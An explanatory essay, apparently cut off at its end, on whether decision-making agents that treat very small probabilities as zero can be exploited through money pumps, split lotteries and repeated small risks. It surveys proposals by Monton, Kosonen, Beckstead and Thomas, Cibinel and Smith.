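# Can an agent that ignores small probabilities be exploited? Money pumps, split gambles and defences

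## Ignoring small probabilities, and what a money pump is

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. It compares prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a risky prospect is what everyday speech calls a gamble. Under the standard account, expected utility theory, every outcome o has a utility u(o), a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of a prospect X adds up the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability in X:

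EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

A rational agent, on this account, picks the prospect with the highest total.

Expected utility theory runs into trouble when an outcome has a tiny probability but an enormous utility, because the product of the two can outweigh any modest certain good. Some philosophers answer that an agent should treat every probability below some threshold as zero and maximize expected utility over the remaining outcomes. Such an agent is called a probability discounter. Critics reply that a trader who knows the agent's rule can take its money, and they make this objection precise with a device called a money pump.

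### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

*Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen 2025) starts from a choice between charities. One saves one life for certain. Another has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, and an expected utility maximizer prefers it because it saves ten lives in expectation. The expectation stays the same if the probability falls and the number of people rises in proportion, so the maximizer also prefers a charity with a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people. A donor who chooses that charity lets one person die and will almost certainly save no one. Fanaticism is the general view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, however small, some payoff is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the finite good for sure.

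The best-known case is Pascal's Mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a small sum. If you think he is lying but allow one chance in a quadrillion that he is not, the offer is worth a thousand happy days in expectation, and you should pay. If you are more sceptical, he can promise more. Peter Baumann replies that your trust should fall faster than the promise grows. That may be sensible about muggers, but it doesn't solve the general problem, because a gamble with the same probabilities and payoffs could come from a source you have no reason to distrust.

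The St. Petersburg game, an older puzzle, illustrates the same point. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the sum has no finite limit, although three players in four win $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that assuming a rich person gets less from an extra dollar solves the problem only until someone raises the prizes enough to make up for the difference.

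Fanaticism has serious arguments behind it. In a case that Kosonen takes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, a devil visits someone with one year left to live and offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise immediate death. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a percent, and each looks good. After 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹. Anyone who wants to stop along the way has to say which trade was bad, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

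One way to avoid this is to put a ceiling on utility, so that no payoff is large enough to outweigh everything else. Kosonen thinks this has serious ethical drawbacks. Near the ceiling, extra lives add almost nothing, so it becomes better to save some very large number of people for certain than to save any larger number with a probability just short of one. Ignoring small probabilities leaves the value of lives unchanged and instead adjusts the probabilities by which that value is multiplied.

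### The proposal to ignore them

The idea of ignoring small probabilities is as old as the St. Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game in 1713, wrote the next February that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. The letter is in Richard Pulskamp's translation of the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). By 1728 he had realised that he could not say where neglect should begin, and he saw no reason to count a chance of 1/99 but drop one of 1/100. He valued a game with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on at 2 coins in 1728 and 2½ in 1732, because he left out the case with probability 1/32 the first time and counted it the second.

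Later writers proposed specific thresholds for ignoring a probability. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 dies within the day, because he thought reasonable people give that risk no thought. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768.

The leading modern defence comes from Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that expected utility maximizers in cases like these will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason, and that we ought to discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities attached to them. He suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he lets it vary between people within reason. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, makes the weaker claim that rationality permits agents to ignore outcomes of arbitrarily low probability but does not require them to. His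 main concern is the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game that has no unique expected utility. If discounters are exploitable, Monton has to accept that rationality requires an exploitable policy, while Smith has to accept only that rationality permits one.

Rethink Priorities gives a more modest reason for ignoring small probabilities in *An epistemic defense of rounding down*. It argues that our evidence is often too coarse to support any definite tiny probability, and that rounding to zero can then be reasonable. This argument doesn't apply to a gamble whose odds are known.

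Here, "discounting" a small probability always means treating it as zero. Kosonen notes that the word usually means counting something for less, as when people discount future benefits. Elsewhere, "probability discounting" can mean just weighting a reward by how likely it is, which every expected utility maximizer does. The rule also needs more careful wording than "ignore any outcome whose probability is below a threshold", because some lotteries have only unlikely outcomes, as Cibinel points out in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023).

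Suppose an agent follows the simple rule with a threshold of 0.001, and its utility equals dollars. It ignores any probability below 0.001 and counts 0.001 itself. All the worked examples use this agent. Its threshold is far higher than Buffon's, Condorcet's or Monton's, which keeps the arithmetic short and doesn't change the structure of the tests. The agent refuses to pay the mugger. It values the St. Petersburg game at $9, because nine flips have a probability of about 0.002 and ten flips fall just under the threshold. If its utility equals happy years instead of dollars, it accepts 6,904 of the devil's offers and refuses the next one. By then its chance of survival is barely above one in a thousand, which many people would already call reckless. Kosonen objects more generally that no threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles and only those.

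### Money pumps

A money pump is a set of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example set in 1955. A new professor can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he values the extra prestige more than the $500 in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference matters more to him than the prestige. He starts with A, and the dean lets him swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. He now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the offers.

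No single trade was a mistake given what the professor wanted, so the problem seems to be the professor's preferences, which run in a circle. A money-pump argument generalizes this story. It aims to show that agents who break some supposed rule of rationality, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds that, for the test to be fair, the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality.

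The dean's scheme fails under that condition. A professor who looks ahead sees that if he accepts the second trade, he will also accept the third and end up with A, $60 poorer. He prefers to stop at C, so he makes only the first trade and pays $20 for a contract he prefers to his old one.

But a different order of offers leaves him worse off. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the professor again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the dealings. The first offer is to pay a small fee and keep A, the second to swap A for B, and the third to swap A for C. The professor reasons backward from the third offer, where he would take C. At the second he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. That makes the first a choice between B and A less the fee, and he pays the fee. Refusing all three offers would have left him with A at no cost. The scheme works only on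 agents who look ahead, as Gustafsson's later paper, *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated*, confirms. A test for exploitability therefore has to specify how the agent chooses as well as what it prefers.

Kosonen describes a money pump against fanatics, so discounters are not the only agents with this problem. The fanatic holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with an extra dollar added to every prize. Once the result is known, it can pay $100 to swap its winnings for a new ordinary St. Petersburg game. It will always do so, because it values the game more than any finite sum. It foresees this and pays $50 beforehand to lock in the ticket, which it could have kept without paying by declining both offers. The pump requires a game with infinitely many possible outcomes, and how much we can learn from such games about finite ones is open to dispute.

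### The axioms at stake

Money pumps matter to expected utility theory because the theory can rest on a short list of axioms. Write X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y", and XpZ for a mixture: a prospect that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Completeness holds if, of any two prospects, the agent regards at least one as at least as good as the other. Transitivity holds if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. The professor breaks this one. Kosonen states the other two as follows:

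- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every probability p greater than 0 and up to 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

Independence means that your preference between two prospects stays the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any difference between other outcomes. If you prefer $100 to $50 and $50 to a broken leg, then some gamble that almost certainly pays $100 and otherwise breaks your leg is better than $50, and some gamble that almost certainly breaks your leg and otherwise pays $100 is worse than $50.

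An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses among prospects with finitely many outcomes as if it were maximizing expected utility. Gustafsson believes money pumps vindicate all of them except Continuity, for which he claims only "almost a money-pump argument".

A probability discounter need not have circular preferences, so the dean may be unable to exploit it. But in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that discounting violates both Independence and Continuity, and that these violations open the agent to exploitation in other ways. Discounting violates Independence because mixing a gamble with something else shrinks the probabilities of its outcomes, and enough mixing pushes them below any threshold.

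### Choices in sequence

A decision tree shows a series of offers, read from left to right. A square marks a choice node, where the agent picks a branch. A circle marks a chance node, where the branch is random and follows the stated probabilities. The probability of reaching an endpoint is the product of the probabilities on the path to it from the agent's current position. As the agent moves through the tree, some endpoints can no longer be reached, and the probabilities of reaching the others rise.

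An agent that ignores probabilities below 0.001 can abandon its plan when the probability of winning rises above that threshold. Suppose a chance node gives the agent a probability of 0.01 of reaching a shop, where $100 buys a ticket with a 0.05 chance of $10,000. At the start, the probability of winning is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which the agent ignores. The probability of paying and losing is 0.0095, which it counts. The agent therefore values a plan to buy at a loss of 95 cents, and plans to refuse. Once it is in the shop, the probability of winning is 0.05, and it values buying the ticket at a gain of $400.

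An agent can handle such a clash in three ways. Under myopic choice, it takes whatever looks best at the present node, without regard to its later choices. Under sophisticated choice, it predicts its later choices, working backward from the last as the professor did, and takes them into account when choosing now. It knows that it will buy the ticket if it reaches that choice. Under resolute choice, it adopts the best plan at the start and keeps to it even when a later preference goes against it, so it leaves the shop empty-handed.

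### Three grades of loss

Different tests of the discounter establish different things. The worst result is a sure loss, like the dean's $60, which leaves the agent with less than it could have had for nothing, however events turn out. No view about how to weigh probabilities can justify such a loss, because the loss does not depend on them.

A nearly certain loss still leaves a small chance of avoiding it. Suppose our agent takes $1 for bearing each of 14,000 independent risks, and each risk has a probability of 0.0005 of costing it $20,000. It ignores each risk as it comes. The probability that none of the losses occurs is about 0.0009, and even one would take all the fees and $6,000 more. An expected utility maximizer would call this a bad bargain with a slim chance of profit. Our agent's position is more awkward, because 0.0009 is below its threshold, so by its own rule it must treat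 the loss as certain.

In the mildest case, the agent pays a fixed fee for almost nothing. It values a $1,000,000 prize at nothing when the probability of winning is 0.0009999, but at $1,000 when the probability is 0.001. So it would pay $900 to raise the probability by one in ten million, an increase that an expected utility maximizer values at ten cents. This is not strictly a money pump, because the agent gets something for its money, however little. Whether it is a defect depends on whether one already thinks that a tiny change in probability cannot be worth a large fee, and a defender of thresholds may deny that.

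## Testing the rule on one gamble split into many unlikely outcomes

An agent that ignores probabilities below 0.001 must still decide what that threshold applies to. If it decides carelessly, a trader can exploit it in a single choice by splitting a likely or even certain result into many slightly different outcomes, each too improbable for the agent to count.

Suppose our agent must either lose $1 for certain or enter a lottery with 2,000 tickets, each carrying a different loss. The smallest loss is $101.00, the next is $101.05, and the losses rise in steps of five cents to $200.95. Each has a probability of 0.0005, half the threshold. The agent calculates expected utility but leaves out every outcome with a negligible probability. This excludes every ticket, so the lottery's total is zero, which is better than minus one. The agent enters the lottery and, whichever ticket comes up, ends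 up at least $100 worse off than if it had taken the certain loss. The average loss is about $151.

The agent has also violated statewise dominance. A state is a way the world may turn out, such as the draw of a particular ticket. Statewise dominance requires an agent to prefer one option to another if the first does at least as well in every state and better in some. Here the sure loss of $1 does better in all 2,000 states. So the crudest version of the rule fails, and its defenders need a better one.

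### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

Kosonen examines a series of candidates in her thesis, beginning with what she calls naive discounting. The agent doesn't simply cross out the negligible outcomes. It supposes that one of the other outcomes will occur, and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one:

V(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o) / Σ p(o), with both sums over outcomes whose probability is at least 0.001

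In the lottery with 2,000 losses, no outcome passes the test, so both sums are empty and V is undefined. The agent might lower its threshold until some outcome counts. At 0.0005 every loss counts, and the agent pays the $1. Kosonen notes that lowering the threshold doesn't help when every outcome has probability zero, as when a dart with an infinitely fine point lands on a board where each spot gives a different utility. A defender of the rule could reply that such cases hardly ever arise in practice.

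But a trader can block the adjustment with an ordinary finite lottery. In this "escape lottery", the trader adds a 0.002 chance of losing nothing and spreads the remaining 0.998 evenly over the same 2,000 losses, so that each has a probability of 0.000499. Only the outcome of losing nothing now passes the test, and the agent has no reason to lower its threshold. It evaluates the lottery as if that outcome were certain, so it values the lottery at zero and enters it to avoid paying $1. It has a 0.998 probability of losing at least $101.

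The sure loss of $1 doesn't dominate the escape lottery, because the lottery gives the agent a small chance of saving its dollar. But the trader can bring back the sure loss by offering two deals that depend on the same draw. The cheap deal costs nothing if the 0.002 chance comes up and $1 otherwise. The ruinous deal costs ten cents if the 0.002 chance comes up, and otherwise one of the 2,000 losses. Under naive discounting, the cheap deal is worth −$0.998 and the ruinous deal −$0.10, so the agent takes the ruinous deal even though it is worse in every state.

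The difficulty may come from how the agent lists outcomes. Martin Smith (2022) gives an everyday example in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, where a "de minimis" risk is one small enough to ignore legitimately. (He is not the Smith who defended ignoring small probabilities in 2014.) In the example, he wants to drill into a wall and learns that one in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown. If he ignores probabilities below one in 15,000, he must still take account of asbestos dust, which has a probability of one in 10,000. But if he lists blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000 and he can ignore both. Expected utility theory gives the same answer with either list.

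Kosonen's remedy treats two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This settles the asbestos case, since the two kinds are equally harmful. It doesn't help with the lotteries, because the agent would rather lose $101.00 than $101.05, and a trader can always split a likely result into outcomes that differ by a few cents. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise the same objection using good outcomes. If the devil offers ten happy years with probability ½, those years could go in countless slightly different ways. An agent that treats them all as one payoff accepts, but an agent that treats each as a separate outcome ignores every one as too unlikely and sees no value in the offer, a verdict they call patently incorrect.

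Comparing each outcome's probability with those of the other outcomes doesn't help either. Smith discusses a proposal by Lee-Stronach under which an outcome is negligible only if it is improbable relative to some other outcome in the same gamble. This rule never eliminates every outcome, because the most probable one is never ignored. Suppose our agent ignores any outcome less than a thousandth as likely as the likeliest one, and a trader flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent loses nothing. If it lands tails, the agent draws one of the 2,000 losses. Each loss now has a probability of 0.00025, which is 1/2,000 the probability of heads. The agent ignores all the losses, so it would rather face an even chance of losing more than $100 than pay $1.

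### Adding dominance as a tie-breaker

Naive discounting also fails in a much simpler case. If the agent is offered a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise nothing, it is indifferent between taking the ticket and leaving it, even though it might win money and cannot lose any.

An obvious fix for that failure is what Kosonen calls lexical discounting. The agent compares options by naive discounting and breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, with all the small probabilities included. It then takes the free ticket. The tie-breaker doesn't help with the escape lottery, because naive discounting values the options there at zero and minus one, so they don't tie.

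Kosonen shows that lexical discounting can also violate statewise dominance without elaborate splitting. Her example uses a threshold of 0.03, and the version below rescales it for our agent.

| | State 1 (0.4996) | State 2 (0.0004) | State 3 (0.0004) | State 4 (0.4996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Q | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Q is the same as P except that it pays $100 instead of $10 in state 2. In both prospects the chance of $100 is negligible, so the agent ignores the states that pay it. In P, this removes only state 3. The chance of $10 is then 0.5 out of a remaining 0.9996, so P is worth $5.002. In Q, it removes states 2 and 3. The chance of $10 is then 0.4996 out of 0.9992, so Q is worth exactly $5. The agent therefore prefers P. The higher payoff in state 2 makes Q look worse because it leads the agent to ignore that state.

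A blunter fix is to remove every option that another one dominates, then apply the discounting rule to the rest. Monton proposes to supplement discounting with dominance reasoning. Kosonen agrees that such a filter would remove the violations. She finds it ad hoc, but allows that some people may accept that for a better fit with their intuitions. However, the filter removes only options that are exactly dominated. It would protect our agent from the lottery in which every ticket loses, but not from the escape lottery, which passes the filter because it has a 0.002 chance of saving $1. Beckstead and Thomas note more generally that dominance reasoning doesn't help when one prospect almost dominates another.

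### Ignoring unlikely states

In the comparison of P and Q, the agent ignored state 2 for one option and counted it for the other. It could avoid this by applying the threshold to states rather than outcomes, which Kosonen calls state discounting. The agent supposes that no state with a negligible probability will occur, computes expected utility on that basis, and breaks ties by ordinary expected utility. It therefore drops states 2 and 3 from both P and Q, which then tie at $5, and the tie-breaker favours Q.

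The agent now needs a rule for dividing the world into states, because otherwise someone could divide it so finely that every state is improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen again uses the agent's preferences, so two possibilities belong to different states only if at least one of the options being compared has outcomes of different utility in them. She considers three answers to the question of which options to compare.

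Pairwise state discounting compares options two at a time, dividing the possibilities into states anew for each pair. It can produce circular preferences. A rescaled version of Kosonen's example uses a machine that picks a random number from 1 to 2,000.

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $20,000 | $1 | $1 |

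When the agent compares A with B, it has no reason to distinguish number 1 from number 2, so they form one state with probability 0.001. The agent doesn't ignore that state, so it values A at $20 and prefers it to B. When it compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state with probability 0.0005. The agent ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1. When it compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because the two options pay the same on number 1 and different amounts on number 2. The agent ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing. So it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the pattern the dean used to exploit the professor.

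Set-dependent state discounting uses a single division into states for all the available options. When A, B and C are all available, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, each negligible, and B comes out best. This removes the circle of preferences within any one menu, but the choice now depends on options the agent doesn't want. If someone withdraws C, numbers 1 and 2 merge into a state too probable to ignore, and the agent switches from B to A. This violates contraction consistency, which requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options are removed.

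Both versions also violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some level. Kosonen shows the violation with two independent coins that can land on their edges. One coin determines prospect P, which has a 0.5 probability of paying $10 and a 0.0004 probability of paying $100. The other determines prospect Q, with probabilities of 0.4996 for $10 and 0.0008 for $100. Both give the same chance of at least $10, and Q gives a better chance of $100, so Q stochastically dominates P. But the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge, because each is negligible. In the remaining states, P has a slightly better chance of paying $10, so the agent prefers P.

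Under baseline state discounting, the agent compares each option separately with the status quo, so the other available options don't affect its valuation. But it can then ignore different states for different options, which brings back the problem state discounting was meant to fix. The agent again values P at $5.002 and Q at $5, even though Q dominates P state by state.

All three versions fail when the gamble is split. Whether the agent compares the escape lottery with the sure loss or with the status quo, each ticket is a separate state with a probability of 0.000499. The agent ignores all these states and considers only the one in which it loses nothing. The pairwise and set-dependent versions at least avoid the ruinous deal, because they consider only the state with a probability of 0.002, in which the cheap deal costs nothing and the ruinous one costs ten cents. A baseline discounter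 takes the ruinous deal for the same reason as a naive one.

### Ignoring the ends of the distribution

In all these versions, the agent checks whether each possibility is improbable by itself. Two other versions have the agent consider how probable it is that things will turn out *at least* that well or that badly.

Kosonen calls one of them stochastic discounting. To value the gains in a prospect, the agent takes the smallest gain and multiplies it by the probability of gaining at least that much. It adds the step up to the next gain, multiplied by the probability of gaining at least that, and continues until the probability falls below the threshold. If the possible gains are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the value of the gains is

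P(gain ≥ x₁) · x₁ + P(gain ≥ x₂) · (x₂ − x₁) + … + P(gain ≥ xₘ) · (xₘ − xₘ₋₁)

where xₘ is the largest gain that the agent has a non-negligible chance of matching or beating. It values losses in the same way and adds the two results. In effect, the agent pretends that no gain exceeds xₘ, and puts a similar limit on losses. In the lottery with 2,000 losses, only the worst one lies beyond the limit. The agent treats a loss of $200.95 as a loss of $200.90, which changes its valuation by a four-hundredth of a cent. It pays the $1.

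Kosonen describes two ways to set the zero point for gains and losses. The baseline version measures them as changes from the status quo. The absolutist version uses final levels of utility, measured from an objective neutral level. Suppose a bet costs $20,000 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise pays $10, and the alternative is a sure $1. An agent with no money ignores the loss on either version and takes the bet. An agent with $30,000 also takes it on the baseline version, but refuses it on the absolutist version. That agent is certain to end up with at least $10,000, so it counts the whole difference between $10,000 and $30,010. It values the bet at half a cent under $30,000, against $30,001 for the sure thing. Kosonen thinks the baseline version fits the purpose of discounting better, because the absolutist version sometimes lets tiny chances of huge losses determine the choice.

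Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas propose as a cleaned-up version of the rule, needs no zero point. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the upper tail if the probability of something at least as good is negligible, and in the lower tail if the probability of something at least as bad is negligible. The agent computes expected utility assuming the outcome falls in neither tail, and considers the tails only to break ties. In Kosonen's version, which makes the cut exact, the agent trims a probability equal to the threshold from each end, and an outcome that straddles the cut loses only part of its probability.

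When the agent applies this procedure to the lottery with 2,000 losses, it trims a probability of 0.001 from each end, which removes the two smallest and two largest losses. The remaining 1,996 losses range from $101.10 to $200.85 and have the same average as before, $150.975. The agent pays $1 to avoid them. In the escape lottery, trimming the better end removes half of the 0.002 chance of losing nothing. Trimming the worse end removes the two largest losses and a small part of the third's probability. The agent values what remains at a loss of about $150.77, and it pays the $1 again.

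A tail discounter refuses both lotteries because splitting a loss doesn't change its place in the ranking of outcomes. A trader can split a loss of about $150 into a thousand or a million unlikely outcomes of slightly different sizes, but they still sit together in the middle of the distribution, and the probability of losing at least $150 stays about the same. In one gamble, a tail discounter ignores a probability of at most 0.001 at each end of the distribution. A trader who wants it to ignore more has to offer separate gambles, one after another.

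Tail discounting also passes the test of P and Q. After trimming, both are worth about $5.004, and ordinary expected utility breaks the tie in favour of Q, at $5.076 against $5.04. Beckstead and Thomas give a general reason why it passes such tests. They show that it is an extreme case of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Tail discounting gives the outcomes at either end an infinitesimal weight, too small to matter except in a tie. It therefore satisfies dominance, as Buchak's theory does, and some of the arguments for her theory also support it. Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting "somewhat more defensible" than the common formulation, though they reject it on other grounds. Kosonen also finds stochastic and tail discounting the most plausible versions, but raises a different objection,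 that they violate Independence.

As far as exploitability is concerned, splitting one gamble refutes particular formulations of the rule but not the idea of a threshold. The remaining formulations require much more of the agent, however. To find the tails, it must rank every possible outcome and know roughly how probability is spread over all of them, including those it will ignore.

That demand gives some force to an objection from outside the debate about enormous payoffs. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold has no place in a normative theory of decision, because either following it means ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or ordinary agents with limited minds and limited information can't use it. A certain death could be ignored if it might happen at any of thousands of moments, each with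 a negligible probability. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) restate the argument as a choice between applying the principle locally and applying it globally, and see problems with both. They are replying to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as a useful perspective for handling risk in practice.

The objection that people can't use the rule is most serious when the rule is meant to save effort, as it often is in risk management. Monton and the other philosophers who want to resist the mugger have a different aim, since they think even an agent with unlimited time should refuse him. They can therefore use tail discounting, but a safety regulator who hoped to skip part of the analysis gains nothing from it.

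### Cibinel's dilemma

Even an ideal agent may find no version of the rule satisfactory. When a lottery has only unlikely outcomes and it seems wrong to ignore any of them, a discounter needs a procedure for telling these small probabilities from the ones it should ignore. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel argues that any such procedure either delivers fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or leads to cyclic preferences. (Monton named the rule "Nicolausian" after Nicolaus Bernoulli.) The argument covers tail discounting.

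Pairwise state discounting, as already shown, can produce cycles. Tail discounting can produce fanatical verdicts, though this is less obvious because it seems made to prevent them. Kosonen observes that a tail discounter will pay Pascal's mugger if it already has, for some unrelated reason, a non-negligible chance of an outcome at least as good as the one he promises.

Suppose a stranger offers the agent a one-in-a-million chance of $10 billion. If the agent has no other prospects, it ignores the offer. Now suppose it also has a 0.0015 chance of inheriting $10 billion from an uncle. Trimming the upper end removes 0.001 of that chance and leaves 0.0005. The stranger's offer would add one in a million to what is left, so the agent now values the offer at just over $10,000, slightly more than an expected utility maximizer would, even though the inheritance is unrelated to the offer and the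 offer's odds are the same. If an agent gives a probability of 0.002 to reaching Heaven, and thinks Heaven is better than any finite reward, no finite reward ever falls in the upper tail. Kosonen makes this point about absolutist stochastic discounting, and it also applies to this rule.

The agent can escape by considering only what the offer would change, as baseline stochastic discounting does. It subtracts its existing prospects and ignores the one-in-a-million gain that remains. But Kosonen cites a result by Hayden Wilkinson that any view that rejects fanaticism must either let unaffected background facts influence the comparison or violate stochastic dominance. Baseline stochastic discounting ignores the background, so although it handles P and Q correctly, it must violate stochastic dominance in other cases.

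A discounter should worry more about the fanatical side of the dilemma if real agents often have a non-negligible chance of something vast. Tail discounting does little to protect someone who gives a non-negligible probability to eternal life or to a flourishing future of cosmic size, though it gives people with more modest expectations most of the protection they wanted.

### Ignoring abnormal possibilities

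Martin Smith draws a more radical lesson from the asbestos case, arguing that probability is the wrong measure for deciding what to ignore. He proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal. The more an outcome would need a special explanation, given the agent's evidence, the more abnormal it is. If a 20-minute bus ride takes an hour, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. If your poker opponent beats your three of a kind, you have been unlucky, but no special explanation is needed.

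His theory gives every possibility X a degree of abnormality, ab(X), which is zero, a positive whole number or infinity. The agent ignores outcomes whose degree exceeds a chosen limit, and weighs the rest by their ordinary probabilities. What defeats splitting is the rule for combining possibilities:

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

Explaining why "X or Y" happened only requires explaining whichever of the two is easier to explain. So if "X or Y" is normal enough to count, at least one of X and Y must be normal enough to count by itself. This means that a possibility that counts can't be divided into pieces that can all be ignored. A finer description can still change a verdict, because one of the pieces may turn out to be ignorable. But Smith proves that every decision problem has a description so fine that further detail makes no difference.

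The theory gives the right answer for the lottery with 2,000 losses. Some ticket must come up, so the degree of "one of these tickets" is zero. The combination rule then implies that at least one ticket has degree zero. All the tickets are equally normal, so they all have degree zero, and the agent counts every loss and pays the $1.

Smith wants lotteries to work this way. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, despite a tiny risk of a fatal accident on the way. They wouldn't enter an innocent person in a lottery where one marked ticket means death, even one with so many tickets that the drive was more dangerous. A fatal drive would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, whereas the marked ticket could come up as easily as any other.

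The same feature limits how much the theory helps with enormous payoffs. An agent who follows it can ignore the mugger, because a great deal would need explaining if his story were true, but can't ignore a fair lottery that offers one chance in a quadrillion of a vast prize, because the winning ticket is as normal as the rest. If every sequence of coin flips is equally normal, the agent can't ignore the long runs in the St. Petersburg game either. Someone who adopts the theory to avoid the problem of splitting must accept fanatical verdicts about gambles with known odds or find another way to resist them.

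Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to three objections that Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised to the theory. One is that when two actions have the same results in all the normal states but one does worse in an abnormal state, the theory permits the worse action, even though the other dominates it. Smith is willing to accept this, arguing that someone who may ignore a state may also regard the two actions as equivalent. But he also suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected utility. This rules out dominated actions here, though not in lexical discounting, because the agent ignores the same states for every action. A dominated action can then at best tie, and it loses the tie-break.

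Their other objections are that the theory lets people ignore risks they could easily reduce and risks that are extremely severe. Smith replies that abnormality depends on evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may disregard Lyme disease when booking a holiday, but a bite changes what would need explaining. Average figures for radon in building materials don't make a high reading abnormal, though a clean test of the actual materials might. He accepts that the theory lets an agent ignore some risks of catastrophe, and thinks it should, because otherwise a shopper would have to choose between two supermarkets by the chance of hitting a diplomat's car and setting off a nuclear war.

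A harder problem comes from the combination rule. If X and Y are each abnormal enough to ignore, so is "X or Y", and so is a disjunction of any number of such possibilities. Smith sees the difficulty and describes a roof, damaged in an earthquake, that rests on 20 supports and will fall if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so the failure of any one would need a special explanation. The roof's collapse is then no more normal than the failure of a single support, and the theory may let someone move in without considering it. If each support fails independently with probability 0.0009, the roof falls with probability 0.018. With 2,000 such supports, the probability rises to 0.83, but the collapse is still just as abnormal.

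Smith suggests that the agent could set a stricter limit in such cases, but he concedes that this would look ad hoc without an independent reason, and he leaves the problem open. He also says that a probability threshold does no better, because one can divide the collapse into many improbable ways of collapsing. This is true of naive discounting, but a tail discounter deciding whether to live under the roof adds those ways together, since they all lie at the bad end of the ranking. It subtracts 0.001 from their combined probability of 0.018 and counts the rest.

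## Testing the rule on many small risks offered in turn

A tail discounter adds up the ways things can go badly only within the gamble it is considering. A trader can therefore split a large risk into separate offers and make them one after another.

Suppose each offer pays an agent $1 and carries an independent 0.0005 chance of losing $1 million. The agent ignores the loss, values the offer at $1 and accepts. The trader makes the same offer again. If the agent accepts n offers, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ.

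| Offers accepted | Chance of at least one disaster | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | −$499 |
| 100 | 4.9% | −$49,900 |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | −$499,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | −$4,990,000 |

In effect, the agent is selling insurance. It would need to charge $500 a policy to cover the average claim, and it charges $1.

This is a nearly certain loss, but it isn't a money pump in the strict sense, because refusing every offer doesn't dominate accepting them all. After accepting 10,000 offers, the agent still has about one chance in 149 of having avoided every disaster, in which case it is $10,000 richer than if it had refused. This does little to defend thresholds, because the agent also has a 0.993 chance of losing at least $990,000, which is too large a chance to ignore under its own rule.

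### What the agent knows about the other offers

The scheme works if the agent considers each offer alone. If it takes the other offers into account, the timing of the draws matters.

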